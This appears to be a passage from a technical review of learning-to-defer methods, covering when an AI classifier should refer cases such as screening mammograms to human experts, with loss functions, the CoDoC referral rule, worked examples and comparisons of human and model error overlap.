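Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. For 39.4% of the test images, the expert accuracy calculated from the network's output was above 100%. The correct "defer" output for a perfect expert is 0.5, so any higher output gives an impossible accuracy.

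The referral decision can still be right, because a "defer" output of 0.6 is the largest output regardless of the accuracy it implies. But a hospital needs a valid probability if it wants to subtract the cost of a reading or tell staff how reliable a referred decision will be.

Verma and Nalisnick replaced the single choice among three outputs with three separate yes-or-no questions: whether the image is normal, whether it shows cancer and whether the human will be right. Each output is a probability between 0 and 1, and they don't have to add up to 1. For a woman with cancer whose radiologist found it, the loss is

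−log P(cancer) − log(1 − P(normal)) − log P(human right)

If the radiologist missed the cancer, the last term becomes −log(1 − P(human right)). The third output therefore learns directly from the human's successes and mistakes, as an ordinary classifier would. The system still refers a case when this output is larger than the output for every answer.

This one-versus-all loss reduced the average gap between predicted and actual expert accuracy from 7.58% to 3.01% on the CIFAR-10 images, even after the researchers capped the older method's estimates at 100%. It also estimated a simulated expert's errors more accurately on photographs of skin lesions. System accuracy was about the same or better across the tasks they tried. Verma and Nalisnick warn that one-versus-all classifiers might falter when data are scarce or one class is much rarer than another, which matters for screening.

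*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traced the invalid probabilities to the symmetric form of the loss, not to the softmax, which earlier work had blamed. It proposed an asymmetric softmax loss that gives valid estimates.

### What consistency does and doesn't guarantee

The cross-entropy and one-versus-all losses are both consistent, meaning that a model that minimizes either loss over all possible functions also has the lowest possible system error. But this guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. A real network has a limited size, and a simple model may only be able to draw a straight boundary.

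When the model class is limited, researchers use a second property called realizable consistency. Suppose the class contains a classifier and referral rule that together make no errors. A loss is realizable-consistent if minimizing it within the class finds such a pair.

Mozannar and colleagues showed that the cross-entropy and one-versus-all losses both have the first property but not the second. Cross-entropy lacks the second because its first term penalizes the network for giving the true answer a low output, even on cases that the human gets right and the network will refer. A model with a straight boundary may then get some of the cases it keeps wrong, because training also fits it to the cases it refers.

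The researchers proposed a different loss:

loss = −2 log(output for the true answer + [M = Y] × output for "defer")

When the human is right, this loss is zero as long as the outputs for the true class and "defer" add up to 1. The network can therefore put everything on "defer" and nothing on the image's true class. When the human is wrong, the loss depends only on the output for the true class, as before.

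On artificial data for which a perfect pair of straight boundaries existed, this loss produced a system accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 91.8% for the one-versus-all loss, 89.1% for the cross-entropy loss and 88.2% for a threshold rule. A loss modelled on that of Madras and colleagues reached 99.2%. It is realizable-consistent but not consistent, and it scored only 55.0% on CIFAR-10 images with a simulated expert, the lowest of the seven methods. Mozannar and Sontag had already found that a network trained this way on CIFAR-10 never referred anything. The classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the human's stayed the same, so keeping every case gave a lower training loss than referring some.

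Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was also consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it was, provided that referral is penalized only for the human's errors. They also found a related loss that has both kinds of consistency and can penalize referral for other reasons, such as the time a reading takes.

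Neither guarantee covers the many real problems in which the model is limited and no perfect pair exists. Mao, Mohri and Zhong prove error bounds for limited models that don't require a perfect pair, but the bounds contain a correction term that may not vanish. In their experiments, the choice among six losses made little difference to system accuracy, which ranged from 91.6% to 92.2% on hate-speech detection, from 66.0% to 66.8% on predicting reoffending and from 96.3% to 96.8% on CIFAR-10 photographs labelled by people. Many of these differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

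### Letting a small model neglect some cases

The argument for training the classifier and the deferral policy together is that a limited model will always make some errors, and joint training can shift those errors to cases that the human will handle. The optimal rule doesn't by itself require joint training, since a developer could train the best possible classifier, estimate the human's accuracy separately and compare it with the classifier's.

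Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary. The human is perfect on the larger group, where no straight boundary works. If the classifier is trained on all the cases, the larger group has more influence on the boundary, which ends up fitting neither group. If the referral rule sends the larger group to the human, the classifier only has to fit the smaller one, which a straight boundary separates well.

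On 200 artificial data sets, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points, but only when the loss left out the true answer on every case that the human got right. With the consistent version of the loss, joint training did no better than separate training, because the simple classifier was still being trained to fit the cases it should have referred.

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) tried joint training with real human answers in *Learning to Complement Humans*. The first task was to sort galaxies into five classes. The human answer came from a single volunteer, and the correct answer from the consensus of more than 30. The second task was to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using 127 microscope slides read by pathologists under time pressure. A pathologist with unlimited time supplied the correct answers. After consulting the human,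 some of their systems combined the human's answer with the model's own evidence, which goes slightly beyond referral.

Joint training helped small models most in these combined systems. The gains below are average reductions in the sum of classification errors and the cost of consulting humans.

| Task | Model | Average reduction from joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% |
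| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 units | 8.9% |
| Lymph nodes | One layer | 4.5% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 20 units | 1.8% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 50 units | 0.03% |

When the researchers counted a missed cancer as twice as serious as a false alarm, the average gain for the largest lymph-node model rose from 0.03% to 1.7%. They suggest that joint training is more useful when a model must choose which kinds of error to avoid.

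Joint training also changed the pattern of errors on the slides as expected. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a region that contained 10% of the slides. The separately trained model had an error rate of 29% there, while the jointly trained model made no errors. The jointly trained model made more errors than the separately trained one in a region where the pathologists were almost perfect. But the first region contained only about 13 of the 127 slides, and some of the differences on this task were not statistically significant.

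### The costs of joint training

A model that neglects some cases is unreliable if it later has to decide them. Mozannar and colleagues warn that their loss can leave the classifier with high error on the cases it refers, which may be a large share of the total. If a hospital loses a radiologist and has to refer fewer women, the model will start deciding cases it was trained to refer. To fix this, the researchers add an ordinary classification loss that covers every case. This also helps complex networks learn from less data, but the combined loss no longer has the realizable-consistency guarantee.

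Adding a cost for the human's time causes another kind of underfitting, which can weaken the classifier even on cases it keeps. In the general version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, each output's weight is the highest cost among the options minus that output's own cost. If the human is wrong and a reading costs 0.1, referral costs 1.1, a wrong answer from the model costs 1 and the right answer costs 0. The right answer then gets a weight of 1.1, but every wrong answer also gets a weight of 0.1.

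The right answer has 92% of the total weight when there are two possible answers, 55% when there are ten, and 10% when there are 100. With 100 answers, the network is training towards a blurred target in which the right answer barely stands out. According to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), this blurring was identified in both the cross-entropy and the one-versus-all losses by *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022). That paper avoids it by fitting the referral rule after the classifier. *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) keeps joint training and uses a consistent loss that reduces the problem. The blurring should affect a yes-or-no screening decision much less than a diagnosis with dozens of possible answers.

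The need for human answers is a bigger obstacle in medicine. In its basic form, joint training requires both the correct answer and a human answer for every training case. *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer et al., 2023) says this requirement hinders adoption. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that work on consistency generally assumes these answers are already available or can be collected without a budget limit.

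The human's mistakes are especially informative, but they are rare in screening. Mozannar and Sontag's bound on a learned system's performance depends partly on how many training cases the human got wrong. At 9 cancers per 1,000 women, 10,000 mammograms include about 90 cancers. A radiologist with the 87.2% sensitivity that Leibig and colleagues measured would miss about 12 of them, which is very little data for learning what kind of cancer that radiologist misses.

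Developers can reduce how much human data they need. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, trained a model to predict when people were wrong, and used its predictions in place of the missing human labels for the other 50,000. System accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for separate training and about 95.2% for the people alone. Both methods assume that human errors follow patterns that carry over to new cases or new people.

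Joint training also ties a model to one referral rate. Wilder and colleagues trained models with different weights on the cost of consulting a human, then picked the best one for each cost. A hospital can avoid retraining by moving the cut-off on the difference between the "defer" score and the best answer's score, as Mozannar and colleagues did to compare systems at different referral rates. But the classifier stays the same, and it learned to complement the human under the original division of work.

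### From early results to later comparisons

An early experiment by Mozannar and Sontag made joint training look very promising. They trained a system on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the other five. It reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for a system with separate networks for predicting the image's class and the expert's errors. They attributed the gap to the shortage of data, since their method has to train only one network. With the full training set, the advantage averaged about 1 percentage point across a range of simulated experts.

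Later tests with real people were less favorable. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues compared seven methods, including a plain threshold on the model's confidence. The table gives system accuracy for the threshold and three of the learned methods on some of the tests. "New loss" is their own realizable-consistent loss with the added classification term.

| Test | Threshold | Cross-entropy | One-versus-all | New loss |
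|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert | 74.7% | 78.5% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Hate speech | 92.6% | 91.3% | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| Photographs with heavy noise | 75.6% | 70.7% | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.2% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.3% |

On the nine tests with real human answers, the threshold rule beat the cross-entropy loss eight times and was the most accurate of all seven methods four times. Most of the margins were small. The threshold rule also used some information about the humans, because the researchers chose the version of each method with the highest system accuracy on a separate set of cases, and calculating that accuracy requires human answers.

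The simulated experts probably made joint training look better than it would with real people. An expert who is perfect on some classes and guesses on the rest gives the referral rule a sharp boundary to learn, whereas real people's errors may be harder to predict or may fall on the same cases as the model's. Mozannar and colleagues still recommend their loss when accuracy is the goal, particularly for small models. But they advise developers to start with the simpler approach of training the classifier on its own, training a second model to predict the human's errors, and referring a case when the human seems more likely to be right.

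## Learning a referral rule over a fixed model

Joint training requires access to the model's internals, which hospitals that buy their software rarely have. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) explains that regulation, intellectual property, data-sharing rules or engineering constraints may leave users with a "locked" model, which they can run but not change. Post-hoc deferral suits locked models and, unlike a threshold on the model's uncertainty, still accounts for human errors.

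Google and DeepMind developed CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). In a simulation on past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading while finding as many cancers.

### How CoDoC sets its cut-offs

CoDoC learns from the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true answer (for example, from a biopsy) for each past case. It needs no images (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). The clinician's opinion can be a single radiologist's reading or the outcome of double reading with arbitration. These past cases form the tuning set, which is separate from the data used to train the model.

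CoDoC divides the tuning set into four groups: cancers that the radiologist flagged, cancers that the radiologist missed, healthy women whom the radiologist flagged and healthy women whom the radiologist cleared. It estimates how the model's scores are distributed within each group. From these four distributions it calculates an advantage function, which gives the benefit of referring cases at each possible score. The benefit is the change in

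λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the developers choose.

Referral changes nothing when the radiologist and the model agree, so only their disagreements count. Suppose the model reports a mammogram as suspicious if it scores above 0.5. Below 0.5, referral helps if the radiologist finds a cancer and hurts if the radiologist recalls a healthy woman:

advantage = λ × (share of all cancers that have this score and that the radiologist flags) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women who have this score and whom the radiologist flags)

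Above 0.5, referral helps if the radiologist clears a healthy woman and hurts if the radiologist misses a cancer:

advantage = (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women who have this score and whom the radiologist clears) − λ × (share of all cancers that have this score and that the radiologist misses)

The table applies these formulas to a hypothetical tuning set of 100 cancers and 10,000 healthy women, with λ at 0.5 and scores grouped into bands.

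| Score | Model's answer | Benefit of referral | Harm of referral | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Normal | 1 more cancer found (1%) | 300 more false recalls (3%) | −1.0 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Normal | 4 more cancers found (4%) | 100 more false recalls (1%) | +1.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Suspicious | 200 fewer false recalls (2%) | 1 more cancer missed (1%) | +0.5 |
| 0.9 to 1 | Suspicious | 20 fewer false recalls (0.2%) | 5 more cancers missed (5%) | −2.4 |

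CoDoC refers a case if the advantage at its score is positive. The cut-offs are the scores at which the advantage changes sign, so here the lower one is between about 0.1 and 0.2 and the upper one between about 0.7 and 0.9. If the advantage dips below zero between them, the rule has two referral intervals instead of one.

CoDoC is therefore a threshold rule, like the two cut-offs Leibig and colleagues used, but its cut-offs depend on how accurate the radiologists were. If they were less accurate, the advantage of deferring to them would be smaller and the model would keep more cases.

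Setting λ to 0.5 means counting a missed cancer as 100 times as serious as a false recall, because one cancer is 1% of all cancers in this tuning set and one healthy woman is 0.01% of all healthy women.

### Why smoothing helps

A simpler way to learn cut-offs is to try many pairs and keep the one that performs best on the tuning set. Dvijotham and colleagues call this threshold search and attribute it to Leibig and colleagues. Its weakness is that many pairs may perform equally well.

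Suppose a small tuning set contains only five cases on which either the model or the radiologist is right, but not both. The radiologist is right on the cases that score 0.31, 0.45 and 0.62, and the model is right on those that score 0.12 and 0.88. Any lower cut-off between 0.12 and 0.31, combined with any upper cut-off between 0.62 and 0.88, assigns all five cases to whichever is right. Cut-offs of 0.13 and 0.87 could send far more new cases to radiologists than cut-offs of 0.30 and 0.63, but the tuning set provides no basis for choosing between the two pairs.

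CoDoC uses kernel density estimation, which replaces each case with a small bump centered on its score and adds the bumps together, so each case also counts as evidence about nearby scores. In the example, the evidence favors the model at 0.12 and the radiologist at 0.31. The radiologist's smoothed advantage therefore rises between those scores, and the point where it crosses zero becomes the lower cut-off. Smoothing also stops one unusual case from moving a cut-off very far. According to Dvijotham and colleagues, threshold search is the same calculation without the smoothing.

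If the bumps are very narrow, the method behaves like threshold search, and if they are very wide, they hide real differences between scores. The best width varies between data sets, so the researchers chose it by testing several versions of the rule on separate validation cases. For the British mammograms, they fitted the rule to 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and used about 48,600 others to choose among versions.

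The two methods gave nearly identical results with large tuning sets. On American mammograms, CoDoC did better on new cases when there were fewer than 1,000 tuning cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil say a few hundred training examples are typically enough. That seems optimistic for screening unless the hospital adds extra cancers to the set, because 300 ordinary mammograms would include only about three cancers.

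### What the score leaves out

CoDoC treats two cases with the same score alike, even if radiologists are good at one and poor at the other. Suppose that, in the earlier hypothetical test, the model gives the same score to all 200 faint shadows and all 200 images with a change. The radiologist is right on 60% of the shadows and 95% of the changes, or 77.5% overall. The model is right on 70% of the shadows and 80% of the changes, or 75% overall. If the goal is only to minimize errors, a score-only rule refers all 400 images, and the system makes 90 errors. Referring only the changes would reduce the errors to 70 and halve the radiologist's work.

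A model's score can carry some information about the type of case. In the British data, the model's specificity was significantly lower than the radiologist's for women over 70. CoDoC had no access to age, but it referred more of these women because their scores fell in its referral intervals more often. This made up much of the difference in specificity, though the system still did not outperform the radiologist in that age group. A rule that also used age could have matched the radiologist by referring every woman over 70.

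Dvijotham and colleagues also estimated the best performance any score-only rule could achieve. They allowed CoDoC up to ten referral intervals and fitted it directly to the test cases. Fitting to the test cases would invalidate an ordinary evaluation, but here it gives an upper limit. For two of five commercial tuberculosis models, that limit was very close to the performance of the model alone. A hospital could run this check on its own records before introducing referral. If the limit was close to the model's own performance, the hospital could rule out score-only rules, but a rule that used the image might still help.

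### Rules that use more than the score

Narasimhan and colleagues propose two methods that can use the image. One, threshold correction, takes the optimal rule for learned deferral and replaces the human's and the model's true chances of error with estimates. A hospital can change the cost it assigns to a reading without retraining anything.

The researchers prove an upper bound on the loss from using estimates, and this bound grows with the errors in both the model's probabilities and the estimates of human error. Poor probabilities from the model can therefore make the referral rule perform badly even if the estimates of human error are perfect. Their method trains one network to produce both estimates, so a hospital with a fixed model would need a separate network to predict human errors.

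Their other method, rejector training, keeps the classifier frozen and trains a referral score r(x), which is positive when the system should refer the case. With c as the cost of a reading, the loss is

loss = [h(x) ≠ Y] × log(1 + e^(−r)) + ([M ≠ Y] + c) × log(1 + e^r)

A model error pushes r up, while a human error or a higher reading cost pushes it down. Converted to a number between 0 and 1, the ideal referral score is

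model's chance of error / (model's chance of error + human's chance of error + c)

and the system refers a case when this is above 0.5. If a reading costs 0.05, the images with a change get 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67, and go to the radiologist. The faint shadows get 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.40, and stay with the model. The two kinds of image can get different decisions even if the model gives them the same score, as long as the referral network can tell them apart. If the cost of a reading changes, the hospital has to retrain the referral network but not the classifier.

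Narasimhan and colleagues tested both methods on photographs, using a small classifier that could refer images to a larger network trained on only some of the classes. At most referral rates, their methods were more accurate than joint training with the cross-entropy or one-versus-all loss, especially when they referred few images. Chow's rule did much worse when it referred many images, because it referred images from classes the larger network had not been trained on. When the larger network had been trained on every class, Chow's rule was competitive.

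Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small network to predict the benefit of referral directly. They label each past case +1 if only the expert was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 otherwise, which is how Palomba and colleagues define the effect of a referral. The system refers a new case if the predicted benefit exceeds the cost of referral.

They also tried replacing these labels with differences in probability. One version predicts how much more probability the expert gives to the true answer than the model does. Another predicts the expert's highest probability and compares it with the model's. Both need an expert that produces probabilities, so they suit referral to another model better than referral to a radiologist who records only whether to recall a woman.

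In their experiments, the referral network received the first model's class probabilities but not the image. With 100 possible answers, these probabilities can show whether an image probably belongs to a class the expert knows well. For a yes-or-no screening decision, they amount to a single number, because the second probability is one minus the first. Such a rule, like CoDoC, therefore cannot distinguish between images that have the same probability.

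Giving the rule more information also makes overfitting easier. Jitkrittum and colleagues' network had hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units, yet in one test where the expert's advantage was hard to predict, the version trained on the +1, 0 and −1 labels did well on its training cases but failed to generalize. A network that used whole mammograms could overfit even more easily, particularly if the records contained only a dozen missed cancers. A hospital with few recorded human errors may therefore do better with CoDoC's one-dimensional rule, despite its blind spot.

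### Comparing two weighted copies of the data

To train a referral rule, Soen and colleagues make two weighted copies of the past cases, one for the model and one for the expert. In the model's copy, each case has a weight of exp(−loss/γ), where loss is the model's loss on that case and γ is a setting called the temperature. The expert's copy uses the expert's loss instead. If γ is 0.5 and the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, cases with right answers have a weight of 1 and those with wrong answers about 0.14.

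A small network then learns to predict which copy a case came from. A case that only the expert got right counts about seven times as much in the expert's copy as in the model's, so the network learns to associate similar cases with the expert. Its output estimates the density ratio, which is how common a given kind of case is in the model's copy relative to the expert's. The system refers a case when the ratio is below a cut-off. It needs the expert's answers for training but not for deciding whether to refer a new case.

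At very low temperatures, wrong answers have almost no weight, and the ratio approaches the model's accuracy divided by the expert's, apart from a constant. This can rank cases differently from the +1, 0 and −1 labels. Suppose the model and the expert have accuracies of 80% and 95% on one kind of case, and 50% and 65% on another. Referring either kind prevents the same number of errors per case, but the ratios are 0.84 and 0.77, so the density-ratio rule refers the second kind first. For right-or-wrong losses and a given referral cost, Soen and colleagues prove that some choice of temperatures, which may differ between the model and the expert, gives the optimal rule. They don't guarantee that the same temperatures work for other costs.

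Their experiments used equal temperatures and smoother losses. The tasks were to classify everyday photographs, colon tissue and skin lesions. The expert was another, usually larger, neural network. As in Jitkrittum and colleagues' experiments, the rule received only information derived from the first model's class probabilities. The researchers trained each rule once and moved its cut-off to test different referral rates.

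With clean training data, the density-ratio method and a plain confidence threshold performed similarly. The researchers then made the training data worse by scrambling some labels, removing most examples of many classes, or giving the expert only 20% of the examples outside its specialty. In these tests, the density-ratio method was consistently more accurate than the confidence threshold, which did extremely badly on skin lesions with a specialist expert.

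The regression methods performed closest to it. The one using +1, 0 and −1 labels beat it on skin lesions with a specialist expert and on photographs with few examples of many classes. But that method performed very poorly on colon tissue with a specialist expert, possibly because of overfitting. One of the two density-ratio versions also lost accuracy there, while the other stayed accurate.

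## When human errors change which cases should be referred

Collecting data on human accuracy is pointless if a threshold and a learned rule refer the same cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out when that happens.

### The ranking condition

Write m(x) for the true probability that the model's answer to case x is right, and a(x) for the probability that the human's answer is right. A threshold refers the cases with the lowest m(x). The optimal rule refers the cases with the lowest m(x) − a(x), because the human has the largest advantage there. The condition is that both quantities put the cases in the same order. For every pair of cases x and x′,

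m(x) ≤ m(x′) exactly when m(x) − a(x) ≤ m(x′) − a(x′)

If this holds, the threshold is as accurate as the optimal rule at every referral rate. To refer 20% of cases, for example, each rule takes the first 20% of its ranked list, so if the lists are identical, both rules refer the same cases.

When the lists differ, each departure from the optimal decision adds a loss equal to the difference between the human's and the model's accuracy on that case, adjusted for the cost of a reading. Swapping two cases where the human's advantage over the model is nearly the same therefore does little harm.

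Constant human accuracy satisfies the condition, since subtracting the same number from every m(x) leaves the order unchanged. The condition can also hold when human accuracy varies. Suppose the model is right on 60% of one kind of image and 90% of another, while the human is right on 85% and 95%. Model accuracy minus human accuracy is then −25 points for the first kind and −5 for the second, so the cases where the model is least accurate are still the best ones to refer. The threshold refers the wrong cases if human accuracy drops faster than the model's, or if it varies widely among cases where the model is equally accurate.

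The condition concerns the model's true accuracy, so a poor confidence score can still misrank the cases.

### A thousand cases and 200 readings

A hypothetical service has 1,000 cases in three groups, and its staff can read 200 of them.

| Group | Cases | Model right | Human right | Model minus human | Model's errors | Human's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 98% | 95% | +3 points | 12 | 30 |
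| B | 200 | 85% | 97% | −12 points | 30 | 6 |
| C | 200 | 70% | 65% | +5 points | 60 | 70 |

The model alone makes 102 errors and the humans alone make 106. A threshold refers group C, where the model is least accurate. The humans are even less accurate there, so the total rises to 112. Referring group B instead gives 78 errors.

Ranking the groups by model accuracy would refer C first, then B, then A. Ranking them by human advantage gives the order B, A, C, so the threshold starts with the group that should come last. More staff would not fix this. With 400 readings, the threshold refers both C and B and the system makes 88 errors, while a better rule leads to only 78 errors with 200 readings.

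If the humans were right on 95% of the cases in every group, the threshold would lead to the right choice. Referring group C would result in 52 errors, compared with 82 for group B.

The humans don't have to be that consistent, though. If the other figures in the table stay the same, the threshold is correct as long as humans get more than 82% of group C right, because their advantage on C is then larger than their 12-point advantage on B. Human accuracy could therefore range from 83% to 97% across the groups without requiring a learned rule.

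### Specialists, noisy labels and cases that are hard for everyone

Jitkrittum and colleagues created situations in which the condition should fail and compared a confidence threshold with learned rules. Their second reader was always another neural network, so the experiments test the theory but don't show how people behave.

In the first experiment, a small network that knew all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, could pass images to a larger network that specialized in dogs. The larger network had trained on every image from the 119 dog classes but only a fraction of the other images. When that fraction was 4% or 2%, the threshold performed poorly because it passed on difficult images of all kinds, including many that the dog specialist could not identify. The learned rules passed on mainly dogs, and their gains were largest when few images were referred.

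The specialist was often highly confident about images that did not show dogs, so its confidence was unreliable. If people behave similarly, asking them how sure they are would be a poor substitute for records of when they were right.

Noisy labels also made the threshold waste referrals. The researchers assigned random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, another photograph collection. Both networks learned from these labels, so neither could do well on those classes. The first network was unsure about images from those classes, so the threshold referred them to the second network, which was no better at classifying them. The learned rules left those images with the first network. They also did better than the threshold on a collection with a real label noise rate of 60%.

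Disputed diagnoses may have the same effect in medicine. Lionetti and colleagues point out that majority voting treats an image that six of ten experts call positive the same as one that all ten call positive. If another expert is as likely as those ten to call the first image positive, they will match the recorded answer only 60% of the time, so referral may not improve measured accuracy. A hospital might still want a doctor to handle the case, for example to order another test, but measured accuracy would not include that benefit.

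Cases that are truly hard for both readers, such as group C or the faint shadows in the earlier reading test, pose the same problem even if the labels are correct.

A second reader's advantage can also vary from case to case even if the reader isn't a specialist. In another test, some CIFAR-100 classes had 500 training images each and the rest had only 50. The larger network performed better on the rare classes, and the learned rules identified many of the images where this advantage made a difference.

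The threshold was competitive with the learned rules in the comparisons where the second network had no such pattern of strengths. The learned rules offered little improvement over the threshold when the second network was trained on all of ImageNet, or on CIFAR-100 when every class had the same number of training images. The threshold was also competitive on handwritten digits, where the second network was highly accurate throughout.

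### Doctors' errors on retinal photographs

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with doctors case by case. Both judged whether a photograph of the retina showed diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by high blood sugar) severe enough to need a specialist. The network learned from a large set of photographs, most with grades from one to three doctors. The researchers then tested it on a smaller set of photographs that each had many independent grades and a consensus grade that doctors reached by discussion.

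They treated the consensus as the true answer and measured human error on each photograph as the share of individual doctors who disagreed with that answer. The doctors had a lower error rate than the network on about 5% of the photographs. In a second test set, which had no consensus reached through discussion, they had a lower error rate on about 10%.

Overall, the doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the network's was about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the combined error rate to about 3.5%, so referring some cases to the doctors helped even though the network was more accurate on average.

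The benefit came partly from choosing the right photographs to refer and partly from having more doctors read them. The researchers kept the total number of doctors' readings fixed, so the readings saved on some photographs went to others. If the network classified 80% of the photographs, for instance, five doctors instead of one could read each remaining photograph and decide by majority vote. A hospital that used referral to save staff time would not get the benefit of these extra readings.

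To choose the photographs, Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks. One predicted whether doctors would disagree with each other, as a stand-in for human error, and the other predicted whether the main network would disagree with the doctors. Ranking photographs by the difference between these predictions worked better than ranking them by the main network's uncertainty, though ranking by uncertainty still did better than either the doctors or the network alone.

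The researchers also checked how many photographs the main network could decide without any errors. It made no errors on the 35% of photographs it was least uncertain about, or on the 44% that the two predictors ranked as safest to automate. On the second test set, ranking by uncertainty alone did slightly better on this measure, because one of the three trained versions of the predictors ranked two of the main network's errors among the safest photographs.

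Ranking the photographs by the actual error rates of the doctors and the network gave much better results than ranking them by predicted rates. Raghu and colleagues conclude that better predictors could improve the system substantially. But some of that gap may be impossible to close, because the ranking by actual error rates drew on the same pool of doctors' grades that the researchers used to score the result. It could therefore benefit from photographs on which the doctors had been lucky.

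### How far human and model errors coincide

Several recent studies measured how often humans and models err on the same cases. The overlap expected by chance is a useful baseline. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and a model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases. If both are wrong on 1.5%, their errors coincide about twice as often as expected by chance.

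Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to make this comparison on their own cases before they adopt a language model. They know of no published breakdown of this kind for unaided clinicians and a language model at a site planning to use it.

Some mammography studies do compare errors on the same cases. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cancers that developed in the other breast of women who had already had breast cancer. The study's counts for radiologists and an AI system were:

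| | Radiologists found | Radiologists missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI found | 205 | 66 |
| AI missed | 38 | 145 |

The radiologists found 76% of the cancers that the AI found but only 21% of those it missed. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, the two would have missed about 85 cancers in common instead of 145. Some of the 145 may have been impossible to see on a mammogram, since the women's doctors found them by other means, such as ultrasound or MRI.

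British test sets show a similar pattern. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI system with 1,258 human readers on images containing 328 cancers. The AI failed to locate 13 of them. The median human error rate on those 13 was 62.6%, compared with an average of about 17% on all the cancers.

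In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system acted as first reader and a person as second. The second readers missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. The second readers worked with the AI's marks, so the AI may have caused some of this overlap.

Other results suggest that an AI system can still find many of the cancers that people miss. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied cancers from an Australian program in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The researchers reviewed earlier mammograms to identify visible cancers that both radiologists had missed. Two AI models had sensitivities of 83% and 80% on these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% on the cancers the researchers classed as truly screen-detected.

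People and AI may also miss different kinds of cancer. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that only one of the two had caught. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the humans missed. A learned rule could use a pattern like this if it held in larger samples and could be predicted from the images.

These mammography comparisons mostly concern missed cancers. Referral also affects false recalls, and since cancer is rare in screening, most mammograms referred under a threshold are likely to come from healthy women. High overlap in missed cancers therefore isn't enough to determine which mammograms a radiologist should read.

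Outside medicine, *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, found that people's errors overlapped less with AI models' errors than the models' errors did with each other. On 999 images, the correlation between whether people and a model got the same image right was 0.26 to 0.34 for each of four models, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a smaller difference on 3,957 questions about topics such as deception, factual accuracy and unsafe actions by AI agents. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models and at 0.60 between two models. The researchers took the most common answer among three online raters, drawn from a pool of 416, as the human answer. This answer was right on 62.5% of the questions, while Sonnet, one of the models, was right on 65.3%.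 The human answer was right on 76% of the questions that Sonnet answered correctly but only 37% of those it got wrong.

The ranking condition can hold even when the overlap is strong, because human accuracy can fall on difficult cases as long as the model's falls further. A hospital can check this by sorting past cases into bands by the model's confidence. In each band, it subtracts the share of cases that only the model got right from the share that only the human got right. If the result rises steadily as confidence falls, the threshold ranks the bands correctly. CoDoC's advantage function makes much the same comparison but weights cancers and healthy women separately. Whether the ranking is correct can vary between models, as it did for the tuberculosis models mentioned earlier.

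This check measures only average human accuracy within each band. Two kinds of image with the same confidence may still need different decisions, and only a rule that uses more information than confidence can treat them differently.

### Whether human errors are predictable enough

People who favor a threshold can accept that human accuracy varies and still reject a learned rule, because human errors may depend on fatigue, a momentary lapse or chance, none of which is visible in the image. A rule that tries to predict those errors could then add more errors than it removes.

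This objection can hold even when a human and a model make few of the same errors. Suppose each is right on a random 65% of cases, independently of the other. At least one of them is right on about 88% of cases, but no referral rule can do better than 65%, because nothing about a case indicates which of them is right.

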